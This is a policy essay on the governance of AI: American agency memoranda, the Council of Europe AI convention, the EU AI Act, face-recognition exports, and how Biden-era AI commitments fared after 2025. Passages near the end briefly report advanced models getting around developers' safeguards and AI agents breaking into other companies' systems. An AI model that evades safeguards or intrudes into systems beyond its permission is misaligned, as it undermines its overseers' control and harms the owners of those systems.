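The White House Office of Management and Budget gave American agencies much stricter instructions about their own AI. Its memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 defined "rights-impacting" AI as systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's civil rights, privacy or access to services, among other things. Agencies had to assess such a system's effects, test it in realistic conditions, look for discrimination, consult affected groups and offer human review of harmful decisions. An agency that hadn't done so by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

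The State Department also had to follow these rules. Its chief AI officer published the department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024) in September 2024, the same month as the playbook. The department therefore had binding duties for its own AI but offered only advice to foreign governments and companies.

Trump's budget office replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which covers both rights and safety under one category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff, keep human oversight and offer an appeal. The budget office dropped the separate duties to look for discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable. It gave agencies a year to comply.

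The change is smaller than the two administrations' rhetoric suggests, since most of the basic checks remain. Both memoranda also protect foreigners affected by the decisions of an American agency's AI system, such as a Kenyan whose visa application goes through it. But they cover only what American agencies do, so they don't help a Kenyan whose own police use an American company's product.

### The Council of Europe convention

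The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller (2024) described the convention as a shared baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments".

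Countries that join, called parties, have to:

- keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations;
- identify and reduce risks, with testing before first use where appropriate;
- document systems well enough for affected people to contest decisions;
- give those people an effective way to complain to an authority;
- set up independent oversight with enough powers, expertise and money;
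- consider banning uses they judge incompatible with human rights.

Each party must report on its progress within two years of joining. The convention doesn't create a court, and parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. Many duties contain phrases such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as calling the duties "overbroad and fraught with caveats". This vagueness lets countries with very different legal systems join, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

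The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption", which is a little too strong because governments must still obey international human rights law when they use it. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), ordinary policing stays within the convention unless national security is at stake. The weakness is that a government will usually be the first to judge whether national security is at stake.

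The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's main duties and taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had long wanted the treaty to cover private companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's scope partly to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

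Three signatories have declared how they will regulate companies. Norway will apply the main duties to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply the duties through its AI Act, but only to companies that sell or use AI within the Union. The European Commission (2025) proposed this approach, which avoids a second set of rules but does not cover exported AI.

The convention was not yet in force in early December 2026. By 23 October it had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. There seems to be no public report of a later ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and the Union isn't a member. It then takes effect on the first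 day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories had ratified it on 10 December, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act is already law, and it applies to many companies outside Europe. An American or Chinese company must follow the Act when it sells an AI system in the Union or supplies one there for use. The Act also covers a foreign company if people use its system's output in the Union. For example, it covers a Texas firm that scores job applicants for a Dutch employer, even if the firm keeps its computers in Texas.

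Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned:

- harmful manipulation, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty;
- "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- detecting emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
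- using faces or other biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism and serious crimes.

The AI Act doesn't stop companies in the Union from exporting systems it bans, because it covers the Union's market and uses within the Union. Under the Act, a company in France can't sell software that reads workers' emotions to a French employer, but it can sell the same software to an employer on another continent. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to extend the Act to European companies that sold banned systems abroad, but the final law left this out.

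The Act bans only certain police uses of live face recognition. It classes the technology as "high-risk", so anyone selling it in the Union will have to manage its risks, document it and provide for human oversight. These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators from the Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, hiring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The negotiators also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

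The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, went ahead in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. So the parts of the Act that affect the largest American developers are now enforceable, while people who face an AI decision from the police or an employer must wait longer for most of their protection.

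### Two memoranda on security agencies

The American budget office's rules exclude AI in national security systems, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. Biden addressed these systems in a memorandum in October 2024. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) says the memorandum's aims were to use the best AI for security while protecting human rights and democratic values. An accompanying framework listed forbidden uses.

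The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone. They couldn't use it to detect emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or to make the final decision on whether someone qualified for asylum. They could rely on it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight. Humans also had to remain involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

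Several of these prohibitions protected foreigners, and the one on casualty estimates protected mainly them. Others protected foreigners less. For example, agencies couldn't track people solely for exercising rights under the Constitution and American law, but the Constitution gives little protection to foreigners outside the United States.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum replaced Biden's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* rules out using AI for censorship, ideological bias or illegal spying "against the American people". It argues that AI can help make military operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. This would benefit foreigners, but the document presents it as an advantage of the technology.

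The White House text holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law on civil liberties, which gives a wronged American a named official to blame. But a promise to obey the law adds less protection than a list of forbidden uses, some of which might otherwise be legal. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

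The memorandum also weakens an informal protection. A supplier that objected to how an agency treats people abroad might once have threatened to switch off or limit its model, but Trump told agencies to make sure no company can do either without prior approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These rules have a good military reason, because a system that fails during an operation can kill people, but they leave decisions about acceptable uses almost entirely to the government.

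Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, due by 3 September 2026, and new policies on governing AI in national security systems. These documents could still add protections, and they matter more to people abroad than the general promise about civil liberties.

### Selling face recognition to a foreign police force

Suppose the police in a capital outside the European Union want to connect 2,000 street cameras to software that compares each passing face with a watch list. One company in Virginia and another in Munich offer to supply the software.

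| Instrument | Who must assess the system? | Who may refuse the sale? | Who can complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department guide | Nobody, though the seller and the police should | The seller | People affected, if the seller or the police set up a complaints office |
| Budget office rules | Nobody, because no American agency uses the system | Nobody | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | The buyer's authorities, if their country is a party | Either government, if its own law bans the sale or use | People affected, to an authority in the buyer's country |
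| EU AI Act | Nobody, if all the use is outside the Union | Nobody | Anyone may write to a European authority, but the sale breaks no rule |
| 2024 and 2026 memoranda | Nobody, unless an American security agency uses the system | Nobody | Nobody |
| Export control law | The exporter and the licensing office, if the sale needs a licence | The licensing office | People abroad have no formal route |

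Under the State Department's guide, the Virginia company should first ask the police to state a specific purpose, such as "finding 200 people wanted for murder", rather than "public security", which could include following journalists. It should also talk to local lawyers and residents, and consider whether ordinary detective work would be enough.

Then it should measure mistakes under local conditions. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on the watch list. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand other people.

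- Wrong alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 a day
- Correct alerts: 9 a day
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

A seller could truthfully advertise that its software clears 99.9% of innocent people, even though about eleven out of every twelve alerts would be wrong. If police made arrests based on alerts alone, most of those arrests would be mistakes. The seller should therefore require in the contract that a person check each alert before any arrest, and stop providing updates if the police ignore this.

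The American government can block the sale of a face-recognition system abroad only if the company needs an export licence. Since 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered human rights when it reviews most licence applications, but ordinary face-recognition software often doesn't need a licence. In July 2024, the Bureau proposed requiring one for face-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance, but it doesn't appear to have made the rule final. Advanced chips sold with the software might need a licence even when the software doesn't, for instance if the buyer is in Malaysia or Brazil.

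The Munich company has to consider the AI Act and the Union's export rules, which cover some technology for covert surveillance. If the company learns that the police intend to use the system for internal repression, it must tell the German authorities, who can require a licence and refuse to grant it. However, face recognition isn't automatically covert, and a seller may argue that cameras on public lampposts are in plain view.

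The convention might eventually offer more protection. The Council of Europe counts supplying a system as part of the "lifecycle" that the treaty covers, so Norway's declaration could apply to a Norwegian seller, although nobody has tested whether it covers sales abroad. If the buyer's country were a party, its police would have to follow the convention whoever sold them the software. That is the convention's greatest potential benefit for residents, because they could complain in their own country and language.

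A wrongly arrested resident's one other option is to complain to an OECD contact point, such as the one in Washington or Berlin. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which the State Department's guide draws on, run these contact points and accept complaints from people abroad. They can offer mediation but can't order the company to pay compensation. In 2022, Biden created a stronger procedure for complaints about American electronic spying by setting up a review court for people in approved countries. The court shows that a government can let foreigners complain, though a similar one for private sales would be harder to design.

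### The risk of losing the sale

If the Virginia and Munich companies insist on human checks and the right to withdraw support, the police can buy from another supplier, which might offer no safeguards. The surveillance would still happen, and the American or European company would lose the contract and any influence over how the police use the system.

Some evidence supports this objection. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in 2023 that China was especially likely to export AI for surveillance, and that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China. They didn't find the same pattern in AI exports from the United States. This suggests that the buyers who would most resent conditions already have another supplier, though it doesn't show that conditions led them to buy from China.

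One reply is that a government is more responsible for what its own companies sell than for what others sell, so it may reasonably refuse to help with a crackdown even if someone else will. Refusal can also have practical effects when the alternative is more expensive, less accurate or slow to arrive. In 2023, the United States and other countries agreed on a voluntary code for using export controls to protect human rights. Shared rules at least stop allies from selling to customers that another ally has rejected.

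Some buyers also benefit from the conditions. In 2020, an English appeal court ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force hadn't properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Japanese manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. Disclosing them would have helped the police as well as the man who brought the case.

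Rights conditions are most likely to work with police forces that already answer to courts, and least likely to work with the forces that most need them. A seller should probably refuse to sell to those forces, since a promise in a contract is of little use if nobody in the country can enforce it.

### China's position

The Chinese government has long described the rights to subsistence and development as the primary human rights. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and it opposed using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. On this view, the buyer's government decides whether its police should have face recognition, and a supplier that imposes its own conditions is interfering.

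Many developing countries agree that rights conditions on technology infringe their sovereignty. They need technology for hospitals, schools and public safety, and a foreign government can use rights conditions to protect its own commercial or strategic interests. The United States justified its first chip controls on China partly by citing mass surveillance, and the same controls help it stay ahead of a rival. But sovereignty doesn't protect residents from their own police, who can still follow journalists as the country grows richer.

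China has accepted some human rights language. It joined the consensus on the UN resolution of March 2024, which the State Department's guide quotes. The resolution calls on all members to stop using AI that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. Since June 2025, China has also required organisations to assess the effects on personal information before they use face recognition in China. The rule doesn't cover Chinese systems in other countries, but a foreign police force could ask a Chinese supplier to help with the same kind of assessment. That wouldn't infringe the buyer's sovereignty, because the buyer would set the condition.

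## What survived the American change of administration in 2025

Biden's promises to other countries on AI standards, aid and human rights rested largely on the 2023 order, which Trump revoked within hours of taking office. Some of the work continued, some stopped, and some came back in 2026 in a different form.

### What revoking an order does

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The AI order was number 59 on the list. In the opening paragraph, Trump criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate rules but doesn't mention AI. He gave his reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, where he described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation".

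Trump's revocation of the order cancelled its instructions, so the Secretary of State no longer had a duty to build an international framework. It didn't undo work that officials had finished, such as published reports. Agencies keep their staff until Congress or agency leaders decide otherwise, and final regulations stay in force until the agency repeals them. Other governments' promises don't depend on an American order. According to the White House, 56 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by October 2024, and they could keep following it regardless of the revocation.

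Proposed rules had less protection than final ones. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests every quarter. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have made it final. The AI Diffusion Rule was final when Biden left, so it remained in the regulations until November 2026 even though nobody enforced it.

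Trump also ordered two reviews of what agencies had already done. In the first order, he told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to examine every action taken under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. The second review, in Executive Order 14179, was narrower. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to identify actions under Biden's AI order that conflicted with or obstructed the aim of "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. Until that was done, officials had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permitted.

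The White House doesn't seem to have published a list of what the reviewers found. Under these rules a document stayed in place unless somebody objected to it, so documents that drew little attention were more likely to survive. But nobody was required to use them, and a plan could remain officially valid even if every official ignored it.

### How much the agencies delivered

On 30 October 2024, the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year "on schedule", more than a hundred in all. No outside group seems to have checked the whole year. Stanford HAI came closest with its tracker, and could independently confirm most, but not all, of the early tasks.

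Section 11 of the order, which covered leadership abroad, set deadlines for six products. Four of those deadlines came before the revocation.

- Delivered, by the White House's count: 4 of 4
- Delivered, with a text that outsiders can read: 3 of 4

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guidance on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* confirms the date of the standards plan. The Washington consultancy ML Strategies lists the development playbook and the research agenda among the order's first-year products. Homeland Security announced its plan but doesn't seem to have published it.

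The other two products were progress reports to the President on the standards plan and on risks to infrastructure. In its October announcement, the White House expected both in 90 days, on 28 January 2025. Trump revoked the order eight days earlier, and there is no public sign that either department sent its report.

| Promise | Delivered? | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider contacts with allies | Yes, with no fixed product | Replaced by talks on exports and supply chains |
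| A "strong international framework" | In part, through a UN resolution and the institute network | Abandoned as an aim |
| Company commitments as a model for allies | 16 American companies had signed by July 2024 | Left unused; a new accord followed in 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes (not required by the order) | November 2024 | Kept and renamed |
| Standards plan | 26 July 2024 | Kept, with small edits |
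| Report on the standards plan | No public sign | Lapsed |
| AI in Global Development Playbook | September 2024 | Left unused |
| Global AI Research Agenda | September 2024 | Left unused |
| Homeland Security's international plan | July 2024, text apparently unpublished | No public sign of use |
| Homeland Security's report on cross-border risks | No public sign | Lapsed |

The judgment that the playbook was left unused is based on public evidence. An official may still be consulting it, and an aid charity can follow its advice without telling anyone.

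### The standards plan and the Homeland Security plan

The standards plan survived most easily. The summary of the original, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024), said that the plan "fulfills the EO's mandate", referring to Biden's executive order. NIST reissued the plan under the same title in April 2025, with what the new version (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) called "minor editorial updates". The new summary leaves out Biden's order and describes the public consultation instead. It still credits some of the ideas to USAID, which stopped providing aid two months later.

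NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) contained little for Trump's reviewers to dislike. It supports voluntary, "market-driven" standards, with the government as one participant among many, and it builds on a federal plan for AI standards from 2019, during Trump's first term. But NIST had counted on American foreign aid to help bring more countries into standards work, and most of that aid has ended. An engineer from Kenya, for example, is now less likely to get an American grant to attend standards meetings.

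Homeland Security's plan is harder to trace. BABL AI's *DHS Marks 270 Days Since President Biden's AI Executive Order* calls it the "AI International Engagement Plan". The department meant to work with Canada, Mexico, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries on cybersecurity and cross-border infrastructure. They would share threat information and lessons learned, and look for joint projects.

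Some of this may have continued under a broader plan. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), has an international strategy for 2025 and 2026 to reduce risks to the foreign systems that American infrastructure depends on. The version cited here is dated a month after the revocation, but it covers cybersecurity in general, so it doesn't show that anyone carried out the AI plan. In the July 2025 Action Plan, the White House also promised to help infrastructure operators protect their AI systems from hackers, Cybersecurity Dive reported, but that help was for American companies.

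### Contacts without a framework

American diplomats kept talking to allies about AI, though the subjects mostly changed. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership* describes an effort in 2025 to build a coalition through export controls, technology deals and supplies of critical minerals. The Commerce Department launched the AI export programme on 21 October, the deadline Trump had set. On a generous reading, Trump's officials were still widening contacts with allies and explaining American policy, as Biden's order had asked.

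They dropped the common framework those contacts were supposed to produce. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation argued for "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sovereignty here means a country runs its own AI systems, preferably with American technology.

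### Why some of the work lasted

The standards plan and the playbook started out very alike. Both offered free advice based on NIST's risk framework, and agencies finished them within about two months of each other. But NIST has a standing job as the federal coordinator for AI standards, with staff to do it, while the playbook lost the agency that was supposed to apply it. American companies also had a reason to want the standards plan kept, because they can sell abroad more easily when foreign standards suit their products. The health ministries that might have used the playbook had much less influence in Washington.

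Staff and money can't be the whole explanation, though. The State Department shared responsibility for the research agenda and still exists, but there is no sign that it has used the agenda. Homeland Security also kept its staff.

Whether the new government shared the purpose of the work explains these cases better. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports sought worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models", so standards officials had a good reason to carry on. The order provided no such reason to study how AI affects jobs in poorer countries, which was one of the research agenda's main subjects.

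Foreign partners probably saved the institute network. It had nine members besides the United States, and Britain took over the coordination, so the work didn't depend on American enthusiasm. The partners could keep the forum going, but they couldn't make the United States contribute as much as before, as the later joint tests suggest.

The American institute also benefited from Biden's October 2024 security memorandum, which made it the centre of the government's model testing, as the Department of Commerce announced at the time. The memorandum stayed in force 17 months longer than Biden's executive order on AI. By the time Trump replaced the memorandum, the institute had a new name and a place in the Action Plan.

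Ten promises are too few to prove any of this, especially since the standards plan had almost every advantage and the playbook had almost none. Work that produces documents is also easier to find in public evidence. If American and Canadian officials are privately exchanging warnings about AI attacks on power lines, Homeland Security's plan has done better than it appears to in the table.

### Early testing comes back

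If a shared purpose matters most, abandoned work should return when the government's worries change, and return faster where trained staff remain. Testing models before release fits this prediction fairly well.

Under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the American AI Safety Institute test their models early. Biden's executive order on AI also used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report their own safety tests. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, but the institute remained.

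In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute, CAISI, early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). If the administration had closed the institute, it would have needed to hire testers before it could evaluate the models.

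Trump then set up a wider scheme in his order of 2 June. Companies can give the government access to a frontier model 30 days before its release, so that officials can look for threats to computer systems. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, contains differing views on how new this is. Nitansha Bansal sees a possible turning point, from innovation "at all costs" to innovation "with caution". Will LaRivee thinks the order mostly formalises what companies and officials were already doing.

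Tess deBlanc-Knowles points out that testing models for their hacking ability had been part of CAISI's job, and that the new scheme creates a second track alongside CAISI's. This is a problem for the explanation based on staff. CAISI's survival helped the government restart testing quickly but didn't guarantee that CAISI would get the work. Companies may now be unsure which agency to deal with.

The change also owes a lot to events since Biden left office. Klare cites evidence of advanced models getting around their developers' safeguards, and a quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council notes that the government took roughly two months to organise its response to Mythos, which makes a 30-day window look short.

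Early testing resumed, but it offers other countries less than before. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prioritizes defending American military and civilian networks and protecting critical infrastructure. LaRivee sees a narrow chance of agreement with other countries on common tests and channels for reporting software flaws, but considers sweeping safety agreements unlikely.

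Even Americans can't see how the scheme works. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump on 9 September 2026 to publish the framework for these reviews. An allied institute would need the same information to make its own tests compatible with the American ones.

### The White House Accord

Biden's other voluntary arrangement was a set of company promises from 2023, including security testing by outside experts before release. Fifteen companies had signed by that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Section 11 required the State Department to encourage allies to support similar commitments. Trump didn't need to revoke the promises because they were the companies' own, and his administration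 doesn't seem to have used them in 2025.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed promises under Biden. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had made those earlier promises too, but did not sign the accord.

The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their models from accidentally hacking into other systems. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It mentions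 possible future laws or regulations but doesn't specify any.

Pressure probably explains the return of something so similar to the 2023 promises. Staff can't, because no office or budget had kept those promises alive. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and congressional elections were five weeks away. The arrangement also suited the companies, which police themselves and avoid a licensing law for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

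Neither Basu nor The Straits Times mentions any role for foreign governments in the Accord. Biden's officials had wanted other countries to copy the American commitments, and 16 companies from several countries made related promises in Seoul in 2024. An ally could copy the Accord without an invitation, but it would then have to decide whether to accept the American auditors' findings or make the companies pay for a second audit.

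### Two readings of the record

One reading is that Trump reversed Biden's policy. He revoked the order on his first day and told officials to identify anything in it that hindered American dominance. The compulsory safety reports and the work on an international framework ended, and the playbook and research agenda lost their main user. On this view, the testing scheme and the Accord are Trump's own response to the dangers of 2026, and they resemble Biden's measures because governments have only a few ways to deal with powerful companies they don't want to regulate.

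The other reading is that much of the policy continued under different names. The American institute still tests models, the United States still belongs to the institute network, and NIST still has its standards plan. The government again relies on voluntary promises from largely the same companies. Supporters of this view can add that Trump ended less than the revocation suggests, because Biden's international measures were weaker than they sounded, with no budget for the playbook or deadline for the framework.

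The two readings differ mostly in what they count. There is a good deal of continuity in methods such as testing, standards and voluntary commitments, but much less in what the policy offers the people it was meant to help. A tester in Ottawa still has American colleagues to compare methods with, and has mainly lost the assurance of hearing what they find. A health official in Nairobi who expected advice, research on jobs and some part in writing common principles has instead been invited to buy American technology.

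## Choosing a legal form that lasts

Biden could have put some of his 2023 promises to other countries in a form that Trump couldn't cancel with a signature. A statute or treaty would have taken longer and might have failed in Congress. A joint statement with allies would have been much quicker but given them little to rely on. The legal form affects who has to agree before a government can drop a promise and how much the government is willing to promise.

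### What it takes to undo each form

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that two thirds of the senators present have approved. The president makes an executive agreement without that vote, usually under a law Congress has already passed. Both bind the United States under international law.

| American form | Who can end it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign a new order |
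| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | The agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, though many foreign affairs rules are exempt from the first two steps |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | Pass another law |
| Appropriation | Congress | Let the money run out, or pass a law to cancel it early |
| Political commitment | Either government | Stop keeping it |
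| Executive agreement | Usually the president | Give the notice that the agreement requires |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | Give the notice that the treaty requires |

The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, but Trump ordered withdrawal from it in January 2026 without asking the Senate. Congress can block this kind of exit if it acts in advance. A December 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No AI agreement seems to have similar protection.

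A government can also abandon a promise while leaving the law or rule behind it in place, as the Trump administration did for 18 months with the AI Diffusion Rule. A 2015 British law sets foreign aid at 0.7% of national income. Parliament has never repealed it, but the government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and plans to cut it to 0.3% by 2027. The main penalty for missing the target is that a minister must explain the shortfall to Parliament.

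Statutes give less protection in parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where a government with a secure majority can usually repeal any law. An American president who wants to repeal a law needs the support of both houses of Congress, usually including some senators from the other party.

### How long American executive orders last

Most executive orders are never revoked. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* found roughly 1,600 revocations among about 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to early 2021, or about a quarter. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 orders, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Without those revocations, the share falls to about 19%. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript covering orders from 1949 to 2013, reports that presidents revoked 31% and amended 21%.

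In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied what makes executive orders more likely to be revoked. She applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to orders from 1937 to 2013. The results supported her theory that how long an order lasts depends partly on how a president made it and partly on the later political climate. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower later explained that orders made during conflict between the branches of government last longer because they are of higher quality and have wider support.

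That second finding is less secure than it looks. Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president, and repeated the analysis. Divided government appeared to lengthen an order's life, shorten it or make no clear difference, depending on which other factors they controlled for. The most robust result was that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. They were also less likely to revoke orders whose results are hard to undo, such as a transfer of public land.

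These averages are a poor guide to how long an order that makes promises abroad will last. Many orders deal with matters such as federal pay, which a successor has little reason to touch. Recent presidents have also revoked their predecessors' orders more readily than the averages suggest. *Between Two Fires* reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Trump's January 2025 list of revocations had 78 entries, though some were memoranda. The studies cover only executive orders, so they can't show whether the same promises would have lasted longer as statutes.

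### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 through the State Department's annual list of treaties in force, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. Only 5% were treaties in the American sense. After controlling for an agreement's subject, the partner country, the president who signed it and his support in the Senate, Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. A typical treaty from 1982 had a 15% chance of ending by 2012, compared with 50% for a typical executive agreement. According to Cambridge University Press's summary of the published version, treaties also outlast comparable agreements that Congress has authorised.

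Nyarko's figures give a rough yearly survival rate if the risk was the same in each of the 30 years. That rate is the 30th root of the share that survived, and raising it to the eighth power gives the chance of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms.

- Executive agreement, one year: 0.50^(1/30) ≈ 0.977
- Executive agreement, eight years: 0.977^8 ≈ 0.83, or 83%
- Treaty, one year: 0.85^(1/30) ≈ 0.995
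- Treaty, eight years: 0.995^8 ≈ 0.96, or 96%

If the risk were constant, about one executive agreement in six would end within two presidential terms, compared with about one treaty in 25. In practice, the risk rises when a new president takes office or an agreement's fixed term runs out. The agreements that ended lasted only 7.3 years on average, so the share of executive agreements that survive eight years may be somewhat below 83%. The same calculation doesn't work for the 31% of executive orders that presidents revoked, because some orders had been open to revocation for decades and others for only a year.

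The more serious problem is that governments choose the legal form to suit what they are promising. Suppose a president uses treaties for extradition, which both countries will need for decades, and executive agreements for food shipments over three years. The treaties will last longer even if their form makes no difference. Nyarko's controls account for part of this, but not for how long each agreement was supposed to last.

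Nyarko's data do not distinguish agreements that ended on schedule from those that a government abandoned. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, considers this a major flaw. In her random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, more than half had a fixed term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have one.

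Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, adds that the State Department's list doesn't show why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, or the two governments may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Some agreements also stay on the list long after they became irrelevant.

Nyarko's explanation is that a treaty takes more political effort, so only a president who means to keep the promise will seek one. The gap was slightly wider when the president had weak support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, but he calls that evidence preliminary. Swaine points out that senators sometimes insist on a treaty, in which case a treaty is weaker evidence of the president's intentions. A foreign government can probably take a treaty as a good sign, but it can't assume that turning an executive agreement into a treaty would make the commitment last.

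### The growth of non-binding agreements

American governments increasingly avoid both treaties and binding executive agreements. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements, partly through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The United States made more of them over time, especially from the late 2000s. Meanwhile, the number of treaties sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Clinton to 12 under George W. Bush and five under Obama. Executive agreements fell from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

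Officials gave Bradley and colleagues practical reasons for choosing binding or non-binding agreements. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding agreements because the agency might lose the money to carry them out. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preferred binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment. An antitrust official described non-binding agreements with countries such as China as "trust-building exercises" that might lead to binding ones later. The US-China agreement on AI incidents fits that description fairly well.

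US presidents sometimes choose a non-binding agreement mainly because Congress would reject a binding one. Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran non-binding because he was unlikely to get it through Congress, and Trump left it in 2018. Without that form there might have been no deal, so Trump's withdrawal doesn't by itself show that a treaty would have been the better choice.

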